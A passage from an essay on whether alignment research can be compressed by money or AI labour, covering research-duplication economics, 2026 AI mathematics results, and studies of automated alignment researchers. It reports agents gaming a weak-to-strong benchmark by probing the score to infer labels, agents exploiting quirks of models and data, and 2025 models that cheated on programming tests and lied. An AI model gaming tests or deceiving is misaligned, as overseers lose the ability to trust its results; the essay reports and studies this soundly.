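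The study does not settle the matter, because it covers scientists working within an accepted framework. The newcomers' articles did not overturn the old ideas, and the newcomers wrote correspondingly less elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to fields where people work alone or in very small groups, as they do in most alignment theory. They also did not test Soares's more specific suggestion that some intuitions come only from studying the partial successes and failures of earlier approaches.

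### How much simultaneous researchers duplicate

Economists have a measure of how much researchers get in one another's way, which they call "stepping on toes". If N researchers work at the same time, the rate at which they produce new ideas is proportional to

$$N^{\lambda}$$

Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate when λ is 1, but less than doubles it when λ is smaller, because some of the extra people repeat others' work or are less able.

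There is little agreement on the value of λ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) used 1 in their main calculations and checked the results with 3/4. They found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With λ at 1, output per researcher fell by a factor of 18. With λ at 3/4, the 18-fold increase in staff counts as only about a 9-fold increase in effort, so duplication explains a good part of the fall. Bloom and colleagues saw no consensus on the right value and mentioned an economist who had considered values above 1, because researchers also help one another. Other estimates are far lower, and one pooled average of published results is about 0.2.

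To finish 25 years' work in five, a funder would need 5 times as many researchers if λ is 1, about 8.5 times as many if it is 3/4, and 3,125 times as many if it is 0.2. A field of a few hundred people could not grow 3,125-fold.

Even so, a low λ is not evidence that research has a minimum duration. In this formula, enough people can finish in any time, however short, which is why Trammell thinks the usual growth models need a limit on how many people can usefully work at once. But he believes that in the past a shortage of researchers and equipment usually held technology back more than any limit on working in parallel did. If so, much of the elapsed time in the historical record is due to neglect.

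Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when somebody tries to double the research in a single year than when it grows gradually. A foundation that builds a field over ten years may therefore get more from each researcher than one that hires everybody after the warning. This reason to start early applies even without serial steps. Duplication also depends on how people choose what to work on. *If You Had One Shot* models innovators who decide independently and all pick the most promising approach, which reduces variety and therefore the chance of a solution. The alignment theorists whom Soares described tend to pursue different approaches instead.

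### Mathematics done by crowds

The Polymath projects tested whether many people can do one piece of mathematics together. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed on his blog that anyone who wanted to could work on a problem in the open, posting even half-formed ideas. He chose the theorem that, in a noughts-and-crosses grid with enough dimensions, any fixed fraction of the cells must contain a complete line. Mathematicians had proved it in 1991 by indirect methods, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments and found one.

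The later projects show more clearly what a crowd can and cannot speed up. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by no more than 70 million. A Polymath group took up his method and within months reduced the 70 million to 4,680. Then James Maynard found a different method that gave 600, and the group brought that down to 246. The group quickly improved each method once it existed, but individuals working alone had found both methods.

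Another group started on the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about patterns in sequences of plus and minus ones, around the beginning of 2010. It made partial progress and stalled. In 2015 Terence Tao solved the problem by combining a reduction the group had found with new results by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł in another part of number theory. More participants in 2010 would have had to come up with those results themselves. The early work was still useful, because Tao could apply it as soon as the new results appeared.

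Crowds do best when a problem is already stated precisely. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where strangers discuss the hundreds of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of its most active contributors, Wouter van Doorn, almost finished a master's degree in mathematics and works for a customer-support company. People like him can contribute because each question is separate and anyone can check an answer. In alignment theory, much of the work is deciding what to ask, and Polymath did not test whether crowds can do that.

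### The bias in famous successes

The theories described so far were all completed, so they leave out failures such as Einstein's search for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism. He spent about thirty years on it, until his death in 1955, and never found one, although he was far more experienced than when he did his successful work. Including such failures would make deep theory look slower, or show that some of it cannot be done with the ideas of its time.

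Other biases make theory look more serial than it was. Historians have studied Einstein's notebooks closely, so the story of general relativity follows one man. Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström were developing rival theories of gravity in the same years, but few people now remember them. Conceptual problems that somebody solved in a month are also forgotten, because there is no story to tell. A fair sample would follow every theory that people were trying to build at some date, including the failures. The AI Impacts list comes closest to this because it keeps unsolved conjectures, but it includes only conjectures that became well known.

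Physicists could check within days whether a new theory matched known measurements, such as the drift of Mercury's orbit or the colours of light hydrogen emits. Alignment theorists may lack this advantage, because a proposed definition of corrigibility has no measurement to match. A wrong idea might therefore survive longer than the three years Einstein lost to the Entwurf theory, which is a reason to expect alignment theory to take more time than these cases suggest.

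For the foundation with 15 years left and four years of warning, an early start decides the outcome only if the work takes more than four years and no more than 15. General relativity falls just inside that range if we count from 1911. Quantum mechanics took 27 years if we count from 1900, which is too long even with an early start. If we count from 1925, it could have been finished within the four years of warning, so an early start would not have been needed.

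## What AI mathematics in 2026 shows about compressing theory

The physicists and mathematicians in the historical cases worked at human speed. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in some cases within days of starting. This most directly challenges the argument's third premise, that more money or labour later cannot shorten theoretical work enough. If a foundation can wait for the warning and then rent AI systems that do the work of ten thousand mathematicians for a week, it has much less reason to fund theory now.

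How serious the challenge is depends on whether the machines checked proofs people already had, proved or refuted conjectures people had already stated, or invented the concepts needed to state a problem. Soares had the last of these in mind when he put the search for the right concepts at the serial end of his spectrum.

| Result | Task | Time | AI labour | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
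| Fermat's Last Theorem | Checking | 11 days | A team of agents | The known proof, a one-line goal, remarks on priorities |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Checking | 24 days | Dozens of agents | The known proof, direction by staff |
| Euler equations, no outside force | Proving | About 50 hours | Nearly 100 agents | The question and the prompts |
| Navier–Stokes equations, outside force | Proving | 88 hours, plus 17 to formalise | About 10,000 agents | The question, prompts, moving agents and merging their results |
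| Riemann hypothesis | Proving | Months | Claude | The question and repeated expert guidance |

### Checking a known proof

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. In August, a small team at Anthropic had Claude agents write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The agents ran largely on their own for eleven days, and the staff wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic says the verification was the new part, and contrasts it with AI work that produces new mathematics. In October, the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and had found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

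Work of this kind is easy to divide among agents because the known proof supplies the intermediate statements. One agent can show that step 50 follows from step 49 while another is still working on step 49. The people who discovered the proof often had to find step 49 before they could know that step 50 was worth stating. Discovering a theorem can therefore require many more steps done in sequence than checking it does, so eleven days is poor evidence about how fast machines could have found the proof.

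### Proving a conjecture that people have stated

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a fairly detailed account of how OpenAI's agents found that this can happen.

On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. They set a new internal model to work on all the problems still open. For the Navier-Stokes problem, some groups of agents tried to prove that a fluid's flow always stays smooth, and others tried to build a flow that breaks down. As a warm-up, nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity, and found a breakdown in about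 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to share each group's best ideas with the others. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. It cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

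OpenAI's figures can be used to estimate roughly how long the longest chain of reasoning could have been. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on this problem. If 10,000 agents shared them equally over the 88 hours, each wrote 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 10 million words. A person thinking aloud at 150 words a minute would need about 1,080 hours to say that many, roughly half a working year. Passing an idea from agent to agent could not make the chain much longer, because every step still had to be written within the same 88 hours.

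One agent would have needed about a century of continuous running to do all the work, but the part that had to happen in order was apparently short. On 1 September 2026, ninety years after the question was first asked, the minimum time remaining for a system of this speed was under four days. Estimating S from the age of the problem would have given a figure thousands of times too high.

Other results came at a similar speed. On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and they formalized it in Lean the next day. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs exponential time. Anthropic says its model found the core algorithm of its refutation on 16 October with no human input. According to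 *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, took more work. Anthropic reported in August on an attempt in which Claude extended some mathematicians' existing ideas but could not settle the hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November after months of work with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because the work relied on an expert's guidance, it could go no faster than he could read and choose. Even so, months would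 fit easily within the foundation's four years of warning.

### What the fast step rested on

The argument over credit for Navier–Stokes is also about when the work began. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released proofs that several fluid equations, including Euler's, can break down under a smooth outside force. Tao (2026) described this as extending an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Their method builds a solution by adding one small, rapidly varying correction after another, and uses the slower motion to amplify each correction until it dominates. The older results needed a rougher force than the prize problem allows. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge made slow progress with several companies' models for most of a year before the breakthrough in August.

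OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Who saw what matters much more for credit than for serial time. The agents could read decades of published work on fluids in a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI's staff had learned from the rumour that it was a good time to try. If the agents also used Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas, the chain of research that ended in September took several years and the agents did only the last part. If they found their own approach, their four days of work replaced those years.

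In October, OpenAI produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November but made a similar complaint, that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it builds on.

The reliance on earlier mathematics is clearest in the Riemann case. After a very early look at the proof, Tao thought it used the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a large body of theory connecting number theory with the study of symmetry (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Nobody knows whether a machine given only the mathematics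 of 1970 would have developed that theory in a few weeks or got stuck.

The results of 2026 don't settle whether machines can do the preparatory work themselves or can only finish what people have prepared. The answer matters to a foundation because alignment theory now looks more like number theory before those 50 years than after them. If machines need people to do the preparation, early theorists' work becomes more valuable as machines improve. If they don't, early theorists mostly save a later funder some computing costs.

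### Have machines invented the concepts?

Every result in the table began with a question people had asked. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) used the Navier–Stokes announcement to argue that an answer is not yet a solution. They wrote that a formal proof makes a theorem certain, but mathematicians also want an argument they can understand and use. They added that mathematics is much more than solving problems, and includes developing new concepts and theories and asking new questions. But their essay is about what mathematics is for, so someone could accept all of it and still expect AI systems to be good at inventing concepts next year.

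Tao (2026) had raised a more practical worry on 3 September, a few days before the announcement. Answering the Navier–Stokes question has little direct use, since engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well without it. Mathematicians valued the question largely for the further advances it might lead to, and a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil it for that purpose. In his view, the theorem could be proved without people developing the theory they would otherwise have needed to prove it. That could be bad for alignment, because trainers would use the theory rather than the theorem itself.

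However, the Riemann proof may well contain new concepts. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain its "new ideas", and according to Torres, two number theorists have already discussed what those ideas could open up. But Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempts at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The code may contain an idea as fruitful as Einstein's use of the metric tensor, but nobody can yet identify it.

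Understanding such a proof also takes calendar time, and people have to do much of that work. Torres notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the Riemann proof to take years. But researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of the first.

### What alignment theory lacks

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof in about a day. This meant checking that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and no other, and that the proof is valid. Computers did nearly all the work on the last three checks. The first takes human judgement, but the statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it long before.

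Nobody has vetted a statement of the conditions under which an AI system is corrigible, so ten thousand agents have no theorem to prove and Lean has nothing to check. Even if everyone agreed on a statement, the theorem would still have to describe the system that engineers actually build. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. In mathematics this is awkward but tolerable, since the formal proof still settles the question. In alignment, a sound proof about a system other than the one built would be worse than no proof if it persuaded somebody to switch on the real one.

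Not all alignment theory is like this. Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for their shutdown problem in 2015. Once somebody fully formalizes them, a machine could try to prove or disprove that some utility function meets all five. That conjecture would be much like the ones machines settled in 2026, and a few days of computing might answer it. A machine could also have found the coin-toss and machinery faults very quickly, because both violate requirements on the list. It could not have determined whether the five requirements are enough, or what "shut down" should mean.

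The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar line in an essay on automating alignment research. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields, they can check whether a single number goes up. In ordinary science, they can rely on experiments and on formal methods such as mathematical proof, and he thinks humans have a strong record there. In what he calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and no later result shows who was right. He includes philosophy and futurism here, along with some alignment work, such as formalising the relevant concepts and improving the theory of agency.

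This matters for automation because developers train and improve AI systems by evaluating their output. If evaluators cannot recognise good conceptual work, they may reward work that confirms their existing views, or not know how to judge the work. Alignment researchers already disagree about which human alignment research is good, so Carlsmith asks whose judgement would determine whether an AI system matches the top experts. He still sees some hope, because he finds current AI systems decent at philosophy and because conceptual work never has to wait for an experiment to finish, which might make it easier to automate.

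His main reply is that automating the checkable research would help with the rest. Many automated experiments could test ways for people to judge AI work with AI assistance and could improve the tools for looking inside models, giving people better grounds to trust a model's conceptual work when they cannot grade it directly. He is cautiously optimistic that building AI researchers as good as the best human ones needs no major untestable conceptual advance, though he expects the full path to safe superintelligence to need some. If he is right about both, most of the deep theory can wait until machines can help with it, and the case for starting it now is much weaker. One extremely serious way to fail that he lists is having such AI researchers but not enough time left to use them.

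Formal checking offers more modest help that bears directly on S. Much conceptual work consists of proposing a definition, finding that it permits something absurd, and trying again. Suppose a theory of corrigibility needs ten such rounds, and human theorists take a year over each, mostly to discover what is wrong. If machines could derive the absurd consequences overnight, people would only have to judge whether each consequence really is absurd and decide what to try next. The ten rounds might then take one year instead of ten. This estimate depends on each definition being precise enough to derive consequences from, and early definitions in a new field often are not.

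### More agents and faster agents

Late money can buy two things that are easy to confuse. It can buy more agents, and it can buy agents that each work faster. Trammell is mainly concerned with the limits of buying more. In his model, useful research effort is whichever is smaller of two quantities:

$$\text{useful effort} = \min(R, L)$$

Here R is the amount of research labour and equipment available, and L is the amount that current methods of dividing, coordinating and recombining work can put to use. He calls those methods "parallelization technology". He gives the example of a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. However many of today's engineers worked on it with today's tools, they could not do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times. OpenAI's use of Codex to merge the findings of its agent groups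 is an example of parallelization technology. Without it, many of the 10,000 agents might have repeated one another's work.

What follows when AI systems take over AI research depends, for Trammell, on how fast L grows.

1. If it grows at least as fast as the research effort available, the usual forecasts hold, and technology may advance explosively.
2. If it grows more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
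3. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

He still thinks some kind of explosion is probable. L is limited by two bottlenecks, coordination and serial depth, which is the need for some computations to wait for others. Better organisation can ease coordination but not serial depth.

Computer scientists have a formal version of serial depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, calls a problem inherently serial if adding processors cannot make it fast. Formally, a problem of size n is parallel if a number of processors that grows as a power of n can solve it in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log n. Otherwise it is inherently serial. Simulating many bodies that pull on one another is a plausible example, since their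 positions at each moment depend on their positions the moment before. The definition relies on a standard conjecture that some problems a single computer can solve efficiently are inherently serial.

The definition fits research only loosely. It describes how a family of problems behaves as they get larger, and a theory of corrigibility is a single problem of unknown size. It also concerns machines that follow fixed rules, whereas a researcher can sometimes guess the answer and skip the steps. Still, in research as in computation, if every step strictly depends on the one before, the work can be sped up only by making the steps faster. A complete record of a serial computation is also easy to check in parallel, one step per processor, for the same reason that the agents could divide up the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

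Soares's imaginary project shows how much more the speed of agents can matter than their number. A million agents working at human speed would still need 25 years for the serial part of the project. A thousand agents working ten times as fast as people would finish everything, including the 900 person-years of divisible work, in about 2.6 years.

AI agents already have a large advantage in speed. A researcher works perhaps 2,000 hours a year and an agent can run for all 8,760, which is a factor of 4.4. On OpenAI's figures, each Navier–Stokes agent also produced words about 12 times as fast as a person speaks. Together, these give a factor of more than 50, which would cut Soares's 25 years to less than six months if an agent's words were as useful as a researcher's. Nobody has shown that they are for conceptual work, but with a factor of 50, an agent could waste much of its output and still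 be faster than a researcher. Trammell also expects AI systems to improve their judgement about which research to pursue much more quickly than people can, and better judgement would remove steps from the chain of research as well as speed them up.

Speed only helps with the steps that machines take. Write $S_h$ for the part of the chain that has to wait for people, for example while they decide whether a definition captures what they want, or learn a new theory well enough to rely on it. If machines do the rest g times as fast as people would, the minimum duration becomes

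$$S_h + \frac{S - S_h}{g}$$

In the example of the foundation's 12-year theory, there are four years of warning. If people must do two of the 12 years of work and machines do the other ten at 50 times human speed, the theory takes 2.2 years, so work can start when the warning comes. If people must do five, it takes more than five years however fast the machines are, so work has to start before the warning.

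## How far empirical alignment work runs in parallel

Experiments on existing AI systems look much easier to speed up with money than conceptual steps that have to wait for people. Soares put such experiments near the parallel end of his spectrum. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested how much of this work AI agents could take over. They called the agents automated alignment researchers because each one proposed, ran and analysed alignment experiments by itself. If a funder can buy such work in a week, it has less reason to pay for it years ahead, and early money might do more good if spent on theoretical work.

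### Nine agents on one problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from examples labeled by a weak one. The weak model makes mistakes, so a strong model that simply copies it ends up no better. The aim is to get the strong model to perform as well as it can despite the bad labels. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

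The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student taught by weak model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{student taught with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would be right 80 per cent of the time if it learned from correct labels. A score of 0.23 means the student reaches 64.6 per cent, and a score of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4 per cent.

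The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including computing.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only 112 hours, and these two used only existing methods. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating.

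Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools for looking inside the model. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas. They still scored almost three times as much as the human researchers, but they progressed more slowly than the directed team and finished lower. Trammell's worry about copies of one model sharing the same biases seems justified here, although a few words from a person were enough to get the agents to try different ideas. The agents did worse with more detailed instructions, which made them follow a fixed sequence of steps or choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

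The methods did not always work elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. The researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspected that their simple set-up was to blame, but also found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

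Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Each of the nine agents worked for about 89 hours, long enough for more than forty consecutive training runs, and a thousand agents might have needed many of the same sequential steps.

### Ten known failures

Four months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten familiar kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read a shared survey of earlier research, propose a training method, use it to train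 a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and receive a score.

The score measured the share of the gap between the original model's results and perfect results that a method closed, combined over three to five tests. A method scored zero unless it improved the results on every test, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking, 82 per cent for deception and 26 per cent for sycophancy, with the other seven failures in between. For all ten, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

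Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had each worked in AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers could not try an idea, see the result and improve it, which is most of experimental research. The agents' figure was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. The comparison does show that agents can produce many promising methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour before computing costs, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers.

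In another trial, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, as measured by an automated audit of the ten failures. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

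Chen and colleagues later retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title is more exact because someone had already named each of these failures and built tests for it.

### What made the work divisible

Short training runs made the largest difference. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Training each one takes half an hour, so one chip could have trained all of them in about a month, and many chips working in parallel could have done it in a day or two.

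Because the agents had a numerical score, they never had to ask a person whether an idea was good. The part of the work that has to wait for people, $S_h$, was therefore close to zero during a run. People chose the failures and checked the tests before the run began.

An agent could also try its own method without waiting for another to finish, but the attempts were not entirely independent, because later ones borrowed from earlier ones. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the distance closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. They ran each condition only once, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that 150 simultaneous attempts would have done worse than 30 rounds by five agents that could learn from one another.

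The two studies had different results on whether trying a variety of approaches helps. Different starting directions helped a lot with weak-to-strong supervision, but in the second study the agents' progress did not depend on how broadly they explored, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not help. This may be because the literature already contained good fixes for the ten failures. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods were variations on one published approach. Variety may matter more when nobody knows which approach will work, as in most alignment theory.

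### Where experiments have to wait

Experimental work has a minimum duration whenever the result of one round determines what to try in the next. If the work needs k such rounds and each takes time r, then

$$S = k \times r$$

More agents can try more things within each round, but they cannot start a round before the previous one has finished. In the second study, each agent had time to try about 30 methods, one after another. The table shows how long 30 dependent rounds would take if each round were longer.

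| Length of one round | Time for 30 rounds |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 hours |
| 1 day | 30 days |
| 1 week | 7 months |
| 3 months | 7.5 years |

Chen and colleagues expect rounds to get longer. Some failures may appear only when an AI system has been working on its own for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, and such training takes far longer than 30 minutes. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If each round took three months, a foundation with four years of warning could complete only 16 rounds.

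One proposal is to train a model to predict which experiments will work. Another is to find quick early measurements that predict slower, later ones. Either would reduce the number of long rounds of experiments, but researchers can only learn which early measurements are reliable by running some of the long experiments.

Other experiments have to wait for models that don't exist yet. In the first study, directions that relied on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) mostly failed on the small models but might have worked on larger ones. A clearer case came in 2025, when developers used more reinforcement learning and produced models that cheated on programming tests and lied. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says that this made him nervous enough to write an internal memo. He also reports that Anthropic reduced one serious problem, harmful actions by models working as agents,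 to almost nothing by adding a few sets of training data. More funding in 2023 could not have made experiments on those models possible, but the fix took only months once the models existed.

The hardest step to speed up may be choosing what to measure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise for without gaming them. The second study gives this some support. When agents optimised a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the results depended on people having assembled several good tests, which they cannot do for a failure that nobody has noticed.

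*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this step is particularly difficult in alignment. Researchers can make a model more capable by training it, scoring it and adjusting the training, but they cannot check whether a very capable model is safe by putting it in a position to do serious harm and watching what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply.

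Researchers also have to combine the results. Suppose ten tests each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten pass it is one in ten billion. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all would pass the model if it were false. Then the chance is at least 5 per cent, however many times the tests are run. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make this problem worse, partly because copies of a model share biases and partly because their training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers.

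Interpreting evidence can take years even in a field with good experiments. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the substance that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. The best-known experiment against it was done in 1887, but Einstein did not publish the theory that replaced it until 1905. This 18-year delay does not fit a simple division between slow theory and fast experiment.

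### Theory now and experiments later

A funder who sees what agents can do might conclude that theory should get the early money and experiments can wait. A hundred studies like the first one would cost $1.8 million, and with enough chips they could all run in the same week, so in this view paying people to do similar work years earlier wastes money. Theory may take many years however much anyone spends.

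David Demitri Africa drew part of this conclusion in March, before Anthropic published the first study. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), he predicted that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He advised funders to stop paying for that work and to support people who can turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which questions matter. He thought AI might make turning worries into questions about twice as fast, with no larger speedup for 18 months. Three of the five research programmes he was considering said they had not yet found the right precise questions.

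His argument does not favour theory as such. He expected the automation of well-defined mathematics to come 6 to 12 months after that of experiments, and the gap was indeed short. Anthropic described its nine agents in April, and OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes question in September. A few months make no difference to a foundation planning 15 years ahead. If experiments can wait because machines will do them cheaply, so can proofs of theorems that somebody has already stated. Finding the right definitions and the right tests cannot wait, and finding the right tests is part of empirical research.

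Early experiments also build on one another. The automated studies are better evidence of this than the usual example, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Their agents worked quickly partly because they could read research that people had spent years producing. One of the strongest methods in the first study, with a score of 0.93, began by searching the student model's internal activity for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, a technique human researchers had already invented. In the second study, the methods against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) edited an internal direction connected with refusing requests, which human researchers had described in 2024. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents' score on sycophancy fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, again in a single run.

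Early research may also help to train the agents. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith lists a shortage of data as one way that automation could fail, since alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to judge more. If a funder paid for no experiments until the warning came, agents would have less to learn from and fewer people would be able to judge their results. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, disputes forecasts that most alignment work will fit into a critical period of 6 to 12 months. It argues that useful automated research depends mainly on institutional capacity, which has to be built up.

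Another reason not to postpone experiments is that knowledge gained early reduces risk for longer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models safety research as building a stock of knowledge that reduces every later danger. If the next four generations of AI each carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a piece of research would halve that chance for each generation that follows it, then finishing the research before the first generation makes the total risk over all four 18.5 per cent. Finishing it just before the last makes the total 30.7 per cent. Experiments on current systems can reduce risk this year, whereas a theory that needs 12 years reduces none until it is complete or nearly so.

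However, this favours early experiments only if the next few generations are dangerous. If almost all the danger comes from the last generation, it doesn't matter when researchers finish, as long as they finish in time. The case for funding theory early is then stronger than the case for funding experiments early, wherever theory has the longer minimum duration.

### Does alignment progress depend on frontier models?

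Many people in AI companies would put experiments first because they think researchers learn how to align AI mainly by working with the most capable models. In 2023, Anthropic gave this belief as a major reason for its existence. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* calls it the "capability-enabled safety hypothesis" and reports that critics call it an excuse to build more powerful AI for profit and status. The hypothesis could be true even if the critics are right about motives.

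*AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, makes the case most forcefully. It argues that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so engineers need to observe its failures, correct them and test it again. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. According to the essay, they spent those years on theory that spread some misleading ideas and did very little to help align powerful AI. It predicts that a halt to AI development would bring another "winter", in which plausible but false speculation becomes orthodoxy because no experiment can refute it.

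The record before 2020 is more mixed. The essay's leading example of success is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of this method in 2017, after testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. Experiments on weak systems therefore helped develop a method for aligning much stronger ones. This example supports the essay's preference for experiments over pure theory, but not the claim that useful experiments require frontier models.

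In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose speeding up frontier AI but give two reasons to think that alignment depends on it. More capable models are better to study, because results from weak models may not apply to strong ones. More capable models can also do some of the research.

The Anthropic studies support the second reason more clearly than the first. The research agents ran on some of the best models of the time, but most of the models they studied were tiny. In the first study, the teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had four billion. Evidence for the first reason is mixed. The method from the first study gained almost nothing on Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that results from small models can be misleading. In the second study, the methods worked on models several times larger, but these were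 still small by the standards of 2026.

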